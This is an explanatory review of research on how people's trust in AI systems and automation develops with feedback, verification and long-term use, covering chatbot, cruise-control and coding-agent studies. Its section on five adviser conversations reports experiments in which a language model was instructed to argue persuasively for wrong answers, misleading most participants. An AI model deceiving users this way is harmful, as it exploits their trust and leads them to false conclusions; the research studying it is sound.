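They learned much less about the separate topics. Their estimates came to differ by topic, so they weren't judging the AI by a single level of ability. But they assumed its abilities were much more closely linked across topics than a person's, although the actual scores of people and AI varied between topics in similar ways. With the weaker AI, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics after the first round. This made their overall trust more accurate but gave them a less accurate idea of the AI's strengths, because on average they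 had already been underestimating it in mathematics and video games.

This experiment made topic learning hard. Each topic came up only four times, and participants saw a score for a whole set rather than which questions the AI got wrong. But more feedback isn't always enough. In the delegation experiment described earlier, a third of the participants who worked with Morgan still gave it both kinds of problem after 60 decisions.

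Some people hardly seem to adjust at all. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 240 people used a simulated assistant for ten tasks each in grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After every task, participants learned whether the assistant had been right and rated how likely it was to be right in future, from 0 to 100. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju later reanalysed their data in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) and found that the rating didn't change in 67.3% of cases.

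On average, the ratings moved about half as far as Bayes' rule implied, but those that changed moved about 95% as far. An average can therefore give a false impression of steady, cautious learning when it combines many unchanged ratings with a few large changes. The 95% figure doesn't mean that people are nearly ideal learners, because it leaves out every rating that stayed the same.

People's confidence can change slightly without their ratings changing, since someone who goes from 80% to 82% may not bother to move the slider. But the people who never changed a rating were, on average, about 30 points away from the assistant's actual accuracy at the start of each kind of task and just as far off at the end, even though the feedback they saw was as surprising as everyone else's. Among the others, the gap shrank from about 31 points to 21.

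### Do these results carry over to language models?

Much of the evidence on how people respond to AI errors comes from tools that choose between a few possible answers. Anthis and colleagues say it is unclear how far these findings extend to systems that produce open-ended text or images. In their experiment, they showed the diagrams roughly from easiest to hardest, or the reverse, to make the pattern of errors easier to notice, but everyday requests don't come in such an order.

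People also have fewer errors to learn from when a language model is good. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, participants saw about 25 wrong answers in 50 trials. Someone using a model that is wrong 2% of the time would need 1,250 answers to see as many. Weak patterns take even longer to detect. If a model makes errors on 4% of contracts and 2% of letters, a standard statistical calculation shows that a user would have to check about 1,140 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A user who checks far fewer may miss a real pattern because they have seen too few errors.

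A written request also has no short list of features. The player who worked out Marvin's weakness could see from the start that objects had a size, a shape and a colour. A chatbot user must first think of a feature that might matter, such as whether a familiar riddle has one detail changed. Many useful rules also resemble the version of the game that players failed to learn, in which Marvin made errors both inside and outside the rule. Judging by the figures from *Humanity's First Exam*, models were roughly twice as likely to get a question wrong if it had a picture. Marvin was nearly six times as likely to make an error inside the rule as outside it, and even that difference was too small for most players to learn from.

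Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for patterns in language models' errors that would be worth teaching. They used 4,900 school mathematics problems, which teachers' standards divide into 49 skills. A skill counted as a pattern if the model got at least a third of its problems wrong. The older model GPT-3.5-turbo had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. (The researchers left out one further skill, on which accuracy was 0%, because it would have skewed the analysis.)

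A user who had learned GPT-4o's one pattern perfectly would therefore still miss almost nine in ten of its errors. This comparison suggests that strong patterns become rarer as models improve, but it covers only two models, both now old. Sorting the problems by school skill may also hide other patterns, such as trouble with long or oddly worded problems.

People can find an AI's error pattern hard to apply even after reading a description of it. Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo for each of 20 questions. The participants then read descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and answered again. Eighteen participants became better at anticipating the model's failures. On questions about general facts, the group's accuracy rose from 13% to 87%. But it fell from 64% to 12%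 on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit. Distrusting Marvin on every small object is the same mistake, and it is easier to make when the limits of a pattern are unclear.

Everyday users have some advantages over the people in these experiments. Marvin's players had to learn an arbitrary rule and couldn't judge Marvin's answers for themselves. An accountant who uses a language model for invoices knows the subject, can recognise many errors, and may need only a few examples to see why handwritten invoices cause trouble. Everyday users can also practise for months and test a suspicion, for instance by giving the model ten handwritten invoices in a row. None of these experiments gave people such opportunities, so the results may underestimate what an experienced user can learn about an AI's errors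 on a narrow, repeated task.

The experiments also made learning easier by telling people the right answer promptly, without any effort on their part. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people learned to trust accurate chatbots more than inaccurate ones (67% against 21% of the time) only when they received such feedback.

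## What happens when users are not told that the AI was wrong?

Everyday users often don't find out whether an AI's answer was right. They tend to ask about things they don't already know, which makes wrong answers hard to notice. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may take months to appear, and they usually have several causes. Someone who doesn't get a job can't tell whether the chatbot's changes to the application were the reason. Some questions, such as why a friendship ended, never get a definite answer. Jones and colleagues give similar reasons for suspecting that people rarely get prompt, clear feedback in real use.

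A decision can also prevent people from finding out whether it was right. If a university rejects an applicant on an AI system's advice, nobody will find out how that applicant would have done there, as Lu and Yin (2021) point out in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. Similarly, a user who accepts an answer without checking it doesn't learn whether it was right.

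### How much do people check?

Users can get the missing feedback by checking the output themselves, but they differ in how often they say they do. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 187 users of language models, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. They found that 38% said they always verified the output, 51% selectively and 11% never. One user wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". About one in seven didn't know whether a model had ever given them invented facts.

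In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% of respondents said they always checked factual content, and several described this as routine rather than a sign of distrust. Some participants in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) assumed that output was wrong until they had checked it. But *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that people checked only moderately and not systematically. Such accounts are not always reliable, since some of the people Ryser and colleagues surveyed said they verified everything but also relied on AI summaries without question.

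Records of real conversations avoid this problem but don't show any checking that people do elsewhere. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify about 369,000 replies to chatbot answers that contained something to check. In 28.7% of these replies, the user asked the chatbot to back up its answer or disputed it. This figure includes replies such as "Are you sure?", which only produce another answer from the same system. Nearly 32% of the chatbots' answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address that users could check.

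Whether someone checks a chatbot's answer may depend more on the person than on the answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people's own habits had the strongest influence. People who knew more about chatbots didn't check more often, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

### Why checking only suspicious answers misleads

Suppose a user asks an assistant for 100 calculations and 100 summaries of reports, and checks only the answers that look odd. Four of the calculations are wrong, and three of these have absurd totals. Twelve of the summaries are wrong, but they read smoothly and only one looks odd.

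| | Calculations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 4 | 12 |
| Errors found by checking answers that look odd | 3 | 1 |
| Errors found by checking all calculations and no summaries | 4 | 0 |
| Errors found, on average, by checking 50 of each at random | 2 | 6 |

The user concludes that calculations are three times as likely to be wrong as summaries, when the reverse is true. After 1,000 of each, the user has found about 30 wrong calculations and 10 wrong summaries, and is more confident in this mistaken conclusion. If the user then checks every calculation and trusts every summary, they will find errors only in calculations. Checking answers at random would reveal the mistake, but the user would have to check many answers that look fine.

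People also seem to fill in results they never see. Three experiments in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* support the idea that when people get no feedback on a case, they store it in memory as if it had the outcome they thought most likely. The user in the example would then remember the unchecked summaries as correct.

A formula in Trattner's *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) can illustrate the effect on trust. It treats a person's estimate of an assistant's reliability as a weighted average of what they were told and what they have seen:

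estimated reliability = (κ × stated reliability + answers seen to be right) / (κ + answers seen)

κ is the number of answers that the original statement counts for. Suppose someone hears that an assistant is 90% reliable, gives this the weight of 10 answers (κ = 10), and then receives 40 answers, of which 36 are right. With feedback on every answer, the estimate stays at (9 + 36)/50 = 90%. If the person misses all four errors and counts them as successes, it rises to (9 + 40)/50 = 98%. Trattner designed the formula for exercises in which people do learn about every answer, so the second calculation goes beyond its intended use. The theory also assumes that people check less when an assistant seems more reliable. Missed errors would then lead to less checking, which would lead to more missed errors.

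Filling in missing feedback with one's own expectations isn't always harmful. *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007) found that selective feedback did not impair people's performance in a simple decision task. People lose little by relying on expectations that are roughly right, but the danger is greater when wrong answers look just like right ones.

Selective experience can also leave people with too little trust. After a bad experience with something, people try it less, so they have fewer chances to find out that it is better than it seemed. Researchers call this the "hot stove effect". For example, a user who gives up on an assistant's translations after two bad ones will never see the good ones it could have produced. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) argues that most people will underestimate an option if they merely try it less after a poor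 start, even if they reason perfectly.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on how a lack of feedback affects reliance. Participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text message, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The adviser was usually a language model, which the researchers told what to argue for.

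In the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, so the share of people it persuaded measures how much they relied on it.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Persuaded by an adviser that had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
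|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |
| 4: AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. The last conversation was about a question they had been very unsure of, so around 40% would have switched by chance. Students with the always-right adviser relied on it significantly more than those with the always-wrong one. Still, 61% of those with the always-wrong adviser followed it, even though they knew it had been wrong four times in a row. When an adviser that had always been right before argued for a wrong answer in the last conversation,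 it persuaded 96% of people.

Experiment 2 was the same except that its 128 students received no feedback, and the adviser's record made no difference. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder by ending with the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and having the adviser always argue for the wrong answer. Without feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong talked 48% of students out of their right answer, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. This difference could be due to chance, but there was again no sign that students relied less on the adviser that had always been wrong.

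Some participants in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line message stating the "correct" answer. These hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did. A good track record made both more persuasive by a similar proportion, but only when participants received feedback. So people may learn which sources to follow in much the same way, whether or not the source can talk.

In Experiment 4, where everyone received feedback, a perfect record made the AI much more persuasive but had little effect on how persuasive human advisers were. One possible reason is that the human advisers explained their answers badly. Even when they argued for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. These advisers were ordinary participants arguing for assigned answers, so the result is weak evidence about human experts.

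People trusted the AI from the start. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, 83% of those who disagreed with the AI came to agree with it. The main change in reliance was a drop after people learned of the AI's errors, so people who got no feedback had no reason to rely on it less.

Participants learned from feedback that an adviser was wrong, but not why. After Experiment 1, they rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that wrong statements came from honest error or from instructions to mislead. For the always-wrong adviser, the averages were 5.7 for honest error and 5.9 for instructions to mislead, although the researchers had told it to mislead. The cause matters for predicting the next error, because a chatbot that lacks knowledge may fail on obscure questions, whereas one that a shop has told to promote a product may mislead people wherever the truth would lose the shop a sale.

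The experiments are also a limited guide to ordinary errors because the AI was instructed to argue for wrong answers. Jones and colleagues think that AI might be even more persuasive when it errs by accident. But the questions were hard and nobody earned money for right answers, which may have made people easier to persuade. Participants also had only five conversations in one sitting, fewer than they would have over months of use. The adviser's errors didn't depend on the subject, so participants could learn how often it was wrong but not which subjects to doubt it on.

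### Can people notice errors on their own?

Users can sometimes spot a mistake without being told, because the adviser contradicts itself or something they know. Jones and colleagues describe an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) in which people guessed the dates of historical events and learned which advisers were good without any feedback. An adviser who dates the US constitution to 1450 clearly knows little about it. When there are only two answers to choose from, users get no such clue, because neither answer is absurd.

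Participants in the newer experiments did resist some false arguments. Combining all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 90% sure of their answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true argument from the AI than a false one. People who were 50% sure needed advice most but were least able to spot a false argument, with a difference of about 1 point.

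Resisting a false argument didn't make people warier of the adviser. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, the always-right adviser persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, and the always-wrong adviser persuaded 53%. By the fifth conversation, the two were equally persuasive. Participants may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. They had reason to be careful, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

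The AI sometimes abandoned its position, which was a clue that its claim was false. It did so in 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend a false claim, but in only one of the 1,467 in which the claim was true. Users can't rely on this clue, however, because GPT-5, the model in Experiment 4, never backed down in 702 conversations. These models also had instructions to persuade, whereas an ordinary chatbot may back down from a true claim just to agree with the user.

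Without feedback, people may also judge a system by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin had 301 people predict whether participants in speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. A program gave its own prediction for each case. The first 20 cases were ones on which people tend to feel confident. The program was right on 14 of them in every group, but it matched the majority's answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them, depending on the group.

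Everyone then saw the same advice on ten harder cases. People followed the advice more if their program had agreed with them more often, whether the advice was right or wrong. The program that always matched the majority had been wrong on six of the first 20 cases, the same six that most people got wrong, so its users had no way of noticing these errors. A program that made different errors could have corrected some of the users' mistakes, but they would have been less willing to follow its advice.

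In a second experiment, with 466 people, the researchers revealed the program's overall accuracy after the first 20 cases. After that, how often people and the program had agreed earlier no longer clearly affected how much people relied on it. Telling people a program's overall accuracy can therefore correct their overall trust in it, but doesn't show them which cases it got wrong.

Repetition alone doesn't seem to help people learn. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people who received AI recommendations without feedback showed no overall learning. They may have stuck to their own views and judged the advice by whether it agreed with those views.

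### When results come late

People can draw the wrong conclusions from feedback that arrives after a long series of decisions. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play a naval game with two AI advisers. One recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and the other how many to use for attack. Each game lasted up to seven minutes, and the final score reflected all the decisions together.

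The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players did best when they sent defenders late and gradually, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once, as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, players noticed that something was wrong, but they often kept the same defence and delayed their attack instead, which affected the score less. The study was small and had no comparison group with immediate feedback. The researchers also inferred what players blamed from changes in how they played.

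### What if nobody can say which answer was right?

The questions in Jones and colleagues' experiments had right answers, even when participants never learned them. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that calibrated trust requires someone who can judge whether the system's output is correct, but that many real decisions have no right answer that anyone could know.

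In one example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail in thick fog, with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The tool is right about the distance, but the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is injured. Whether taking the path was the right decision depends on what mattered most to the hiker and on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can know.

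Benk and Sokol argue that calibrated trust suits "small-world" problems, where the options and possible outcomes are known. In "large-world" problems, people may not know all the options or even what they want, and the AI may also change their goals. Suppose a chatbot persuades someone looking for a flat that a short commute matters most. If that person is later happy with the short commute, they are happy partly because of the chatbot's advice, so their satisfaction is not independent evidence that the advice was good.

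This is a good objection to treating every decision as a question with a right answer. But there can be a right answer even when the user doesn't know it. If a chatbot misquotes a contract, the quotation is wrong whether or not anyone compares it with the original. Advice on large-world problems usually contains claims of this kind too, such as the length of a path or the usual salary for a job. People can have calibrated trust in those claims without anyone judging the whole decision.

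The objection is stronger against the usual way of measuring overreliance. Researchers can't count following career advice as overreliance unless they have independent grounds to call the advice wrong. A bad outcome doesn't prove that it was, because good advice sometimes turns out badly. Benk and Sokol would rather judge whether the decision reflected the person's goals and whether the person used a suitable strategy. They admit that most people would still find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

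Knowing how a system tends to choose can help even when nobody can tell which choice was right. A hiker who knows that a tool compares paths only by length can check the map for shelter before following its advice.

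## How does trust change over weeks and months of use?

Most of the experiments so far lasted no more than a few hours. People who use a system for months see many more results. Their trust may start high and fall at the first failure, or it may grow with each success while they check less and less. It may also become selective, so that they rely on the system for some work and check the rest closely, which, unlike the other two patterns, requires some idea of where the errors fall.

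Research has tracked changes in trust most closely for the kinds of automated systems that pilots, plant operators and drivers used long before chatbots existed.

### The first failure and the second

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system while doing two smaller tasks. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault and offered to repair it. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They had already learned to diagnose the faults themselves, and the researchers had warned them to check the aid every time.

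The aid gave every student a wrong diagnosis at the end. It also gave half of them one at the beginning, and the number of correct diagnoses before the final error was either 5 or 20. In the groups with 20, trust among students who had seen no early error rose for an hour and a half, then fell to slightly below its starting level after the final error. An early error lowered trust sharply, and trust recovered only slowly over the next 15 correct diagnoses. The second error lowered it again, but by less than the first.

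| Correct diagnoses before the final error | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis: no earlier failure | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis: one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Overall, students who had already seen the aid fail were significantly less likely to make an error by following it. But nearly all of the difference comes from students who had seen only five correct diagnoses. Among those who had seen 20, the groups differed by one student, three against two. An early failure may protect people only for a while, though the groups are too small to be sure.

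Students with an early failure also checked more of the information they needed (97.4%, compared with 92.0% for the others), and this gap lasted the whole two hours. Neither group checked significantly less as time went on, even though trust rose for much of that time.

Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they could have used to see that it was wrong, but four of these five seem to have taken in little of what they saw. Counting how often people open the evidence can therefore overstate how much they check.

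### Why failures weigh more than successes

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured trust after every answer. They showed 75 people 150 pictures and later asked them, 40 times, which of two pictures they had seen before. Each time, participants made a first choice, saw an automated aid's recommendation and made a final choice. They then learned whether their final choice was right and rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100.

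| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

In comparable cases, a failure lowered trust roughly three times as much as a success raised it. This may be reasonable, because when an aid is right most of the time, a failure gives more information about its reliability than a success does. Someone who simply kept count would react in much the same way. Suppose a person has seen an aid give 15 right answers out of 20 and estimates its reliability at 75%. Another right answer raises the estimate to 16/21, or 76.2%, while a wrong one lowers it to 15/21, or 71.4%. These changes of +1.2 and −3.6 points are very close to some of those in the table.

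Trust at the end of the experiment was also higher for more accurate aids. It averaged 57 for an aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for one that was right 80% of the time and 82 for one that was right 90% of the time. Failures can therefore affect trust more than successes do without making people's overall trust badly wrong.

The effect of people's final choice on their trust is harder to justify. Trust fell 5.0 points when the aid's wrong advice led people to abandon a right answer, but only 3.7 when they kept their answer, although the aid was equally wrong both times. Errors that people catch seem to reduce trust less than errors that mislead them, so two people who see the same number of errors from the same system could end up trusting it to different degrees. The experiment measured only overall trust, so it can't show whether anyone learned which pictures the aid got wrong.

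The size of an error may affect trust less than one would expect. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, studied people running a simulated pasteurising plant. Even a small sign of incompetence could lower trust a lot, whether or not it affected the plant's output, and larger errors had less and less additional effect. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions, but not to an independent component. This is a simple kind of selective trust, based on how the plant is divided into components rather than on a pattern in the errors.

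Researchers also cite the experiment for the claim that a small error of varying size reduces trust more than a larger constant one. This makes sense because an operator can correct for a pump that always delivers five litres too much by asking for five litres less, but can't correct for one that is off by up to two litres in either direction. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, by Lee and colleagues (2021), and records it as failed. In the repeat, a different quality of the machine best predicted trust, and participants used automatic control more than the original operators had. Neither difference concerns constant and variable errors, so the claim remains plausible but poorly tested.

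The timing of a failure may matter too, but the evidence conflicts. According to *How Can I Trust You?*, a paper on trust in automated driving, one earlier study found that late failures damaged trust more than early ones and another found the opposite. The results may differ because the first study measured trust only after people had finished using the system, when a late failure would still have been fresh in their minds.

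### When success leads to less checking

*Complacency* means too little checking of a system that has usually worked. Reichenbach and colleagues describe how it could reinforce itself. Each correct result raises trust, and people who trust the system more put less effort into checking. With a reliable system, skipping a check is likely to cause no harm, so they learn that it was fine and check even less. Only a failure they notice leads them to trust the system less and check more. In the five-conversation experiments, for example, reliance fell only when people learned of the AI's errors.

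In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone does not overcome it. This may be because people practising with a reliable system rarely see it fail. In experiments described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), between 21% and 75% of participants followed an automated aid's wrong diagnosis after a run of correct ones. People who had never seen the aid fail, for instance during training, were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly.

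Checking less can be reasonable when errors are rare and do little damage, because checking everything may take more effort than it is worth. But people usually have much less evidence of a low error rate than they think. An aid that is wrong 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of giving 20 correct diagnoses in a row. To rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a person would need to check about 300 cases and find no errors.

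A long run of successes may give a person good reason to trust the system on ordinary cases, but little reason to trust it on unusual kinds of cases that have not yet come up.

### Two months with cruise control

Studies of drivers provide some of the best evidence on what people remember about a system's limits. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed and slows it to keep a distance from the car in front. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver must sometimes take over. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (2015), Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues followed 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control. They read the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times within two months.

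The drivers' trust rose quickly and levelled off after the fifth drive, by which time they had driven 185 km in about three and a half hours. This pattern followed the power law of learning. In its usual form, the level after *n* drives is *a* × *n*^*b*, where *a* is the level after the first drive and *b* is a number between 0 and 1. Each doubling of the number of drives therefore raises trust by the same percentage. If *b* were 0.1, trust would rise by about 7% from the first drive to the second, and by the same percentage from the fifth to the tenth.

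The drivers' trust remained stable afterwards, but they tended to forget the limits that they had read about and never encountered on the road. These were the rarest limits and perhaps the most important ones to remember. For example, someone who has read that the system may miss a motorcycle, but has never seen this happen, may gradually stop expecting it.

Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, also describes a simulator experiment that separates trust from knowledge of the system's limits. Each of the 51 drivers received one of three descriptions of the same cruise control, then drove a 56-km stretch of motorway three times within six weeks.

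| Description that drivers read | Trust over the three drives | What drivers learned about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Knew them from the start |
| Left out problems that would occur | Fell steadily | Learned them by meeting them |
| Added problems that never occurred | Started lower, then rose steadily | Tended to forget the invented ones |

All three groups ended up with similar and fairly accurate ideas of how the system worked, but their trust changed in different ways. The group that had not known about the problems got better at anticipating failures but came to trust the system less. The correctly informed group trusted it more after encountering the same problems. Failures that people expect therefore don't necessarily reduce trust, perhaps because they confirm what people already believe about the system.

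The experiment also tested whether drivers used what they knew by giving them a visual side task. Drivers who expected trouble should have paid less attention to the task. Correctly informed drivers did this before difficult situations from the first drive. Drivers who had not been told about the problems did it only after experiencing them once. Drivers who had been told about invented problems were already less careful about them on the second drive. Forgetting the invented problems did no harm, but drivers would probably forget a real limit just as quickly if it rarely came up.

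Other driving research found that knowledge and trust can change separately. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, drivers understood the system better after it failed, but their trust in it didn't change. Their understanding influenced how they reacted to the failure, while their trust had no effect. *Designer Driving* describes an earlier experiment by Rudin-Brown and Parker (2004) in which trust rose with use, and a malfunction did not lower it when drivers had chosen a long gap to the car in front. A long gap leaves more time to react, so this may be another case of people forgiving an error that did them no harm.

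Months of driving don't reliably correct a poor understanding. The AAA Foundation's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models of ADAS Technology* tested people's knowledge of driver-assistance technology over six months of use. Those who started with little knowledge did not improve, and some understood the technology less well at the end. These results may differ from those of Beggiato's simulator study because his route contained the relevant problems and everyone drove it three times, while people on ordinary roads may go for months without encountering a particular limit of the technology. The AAA study was small, and its knowledge scores did not predict how drivers handled difficult situations in a simulator at the end.

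In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, 22 drivers used a reliable system on several drives, and their trust rose a little at first and then levelled off. At the end of the last drive, the system failed. Nineteen drivers stepped in only after they had passed a speed limit sign too fast, and eight of these came within 1.5 seconds of a collision. Two drivers hit an obstacle. The late reactions show that stable, fairly high trust gives little protection when a system fails for the first time, but they don't prove that practice had made the drivers less watchful, because new users might have done no better.

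### What experienced users of coding agents do

Coding agents, which write and run software for users, leave detailed records of what people let them do. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve each action unless they chose to let it act without asking. New users gave this blanket approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on Anthropic's data. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of its work steps, compared with 5% for new users.

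Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. This would be sensible if users interrupted at the right moments. However, the figures measure reliance, and don't show how many interruptions prevented an error or how many errors occurred without an interruption.

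They also don't show that individual users changed. Suppose 100 people try an agent, of whom 20 approve everything from the start and 80 check every step. If 50 of the checkers stop using it, 20 of the remaining 50 users approve everything. The share has doubled from 20% to 40%, although nobody has learned anything or changed their habits. The real data may have come about differently, but doubters probably leave more often than enthusiasts.

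Better models are another possible cause. A user's 750th session usually comes months after the first, often with a newer model that makes fewer mistakes, so giving it more freedom may be right even for someone who has learned nothing about its errors. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the source of the data, describes a gradual shift that suggests growing trust, but adds that some users may have been changing the default settings to suit themselves. Comparing new and experienced users of the same model in the same month would remove the effect of better models. Only following the same people over time would show how much of the remaining difference comes from less trusting users quitting.

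Even a large sample may not show how individuals change over time. Another Anthropic study analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That is fewer than two sessions per person on average, too few to show change in most of them. Average use in the study was 20 hours a week, so within the first day or two a typical user passes three and a half hours, the point at which the drivers' trust levelled off.

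### Approving without looking

Users who approve actions one by one don't necessarily examine them. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This figure alone is not evidence of complacency, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the 30 that a user rejects may or may not include it.

Anthropic had an outside company run a test with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, the testers saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they refused about 5%.

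The test comes closer to measuring calibration than the approval rate does, because the researchers knew which request should have been refused. But the testers worked in a special environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing most manual approvals with an automated check. The decline happened within single sessions, so it resembles fatigue or habit more than a change in trust over months.

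The spacecraft students, by contrast, did not check significantly less over two hours. They dealt with about 20 faults, each announced by an alarm, and had spent hours learning how to verify a diagnosis. Testers who saw 50 requests had to spot one dangerous command among routine ones. People may keep checking a system if it rarely prompts them, and stop if it prompts them constantly.

Users seem to distinguish between kinds of requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of requests to carry out a single action. This could be selective trust, but people also reject plans that contain no mistake because they have changed their mind or want something different.

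### How Anthropic's engineers choose what to delegate

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, survey respondents said they used Claude models in 59% of their daily work, and recalled using them in 28% a year earlier. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work.

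Many users described starting with simple tasks and gradually giving Claude harder ones. One compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes, then for the last stretch of familiar ones, and finally for the daily commute. Others limited Claude to work that was easy to check, self-contained or boring, or to code they would soon throw away, and usually kept design decisions for themselves.

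This is selective reliance, but much of it doesn't depend on knowing Claude's error pattern. An engineer who delegates only easily checked work can catch errors quickly, and errors do little harm if an engineer delegates only throwaway code. Both rules work even if the errors are random. They are also easier to learn than an error boundary, because engineers know from their own work which code matters and how long it takes to test.

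Some decisions do require knowledge of how the system fails. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented but inexperienced colleague might suggest. Only someone with experience would have seen the problem. That experience came at least partly from years of security work, not just from using Claude, so a new user with the same background might have seen it too. Several employees also worried that writing less code would erode the skills they need to judge Claude's code.

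Doubters leaving is a less likely explanation here than among the general public, because the respondents all worked for the company and most had a practical reason to keep using its product. For the same reason, they may have judged it more favourably than outsiders would. Better models clearly contributed, since the engineers said that they kept changing which tasks they delegated as the models improved. Consistent with this, usage records show that the number of actions Claude Code typically completed before needing human input rose from about 10 to about 20 in six months. This might mean that engineers trusted it more, that it needed less help, or both.

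### Why trust can fall while use grows

Developers as a group have not become more trusting as AI tools have spread, which suggests that familiarity does not always increase trust. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that the share who trusted the accuracy of AI fell from 40% in previous years to 29% in 2025, even though more of them were using it. (The 33% cited earlier, from ADTmag, is for the same survey but may cover a different group of respondents.) The share with a positive view of AI tools also fell, from over 70% in 2023 and 2024 to 60% in 2025, according to The Decoder.

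Models improved over this period, so changes in their quality can't explain the fall in trust. Sceptics who started using AI late could explain part of it, but probably not all. The share of respondents who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76% to 84% in a year. If every newcomer was a sceptic, nobody else changed their mind and the respondents were otherwise alike, trust among users would have fallen only from 40% to about 36%. Developers may also have run into more errors as they used the tools more, or started giving them harder work.

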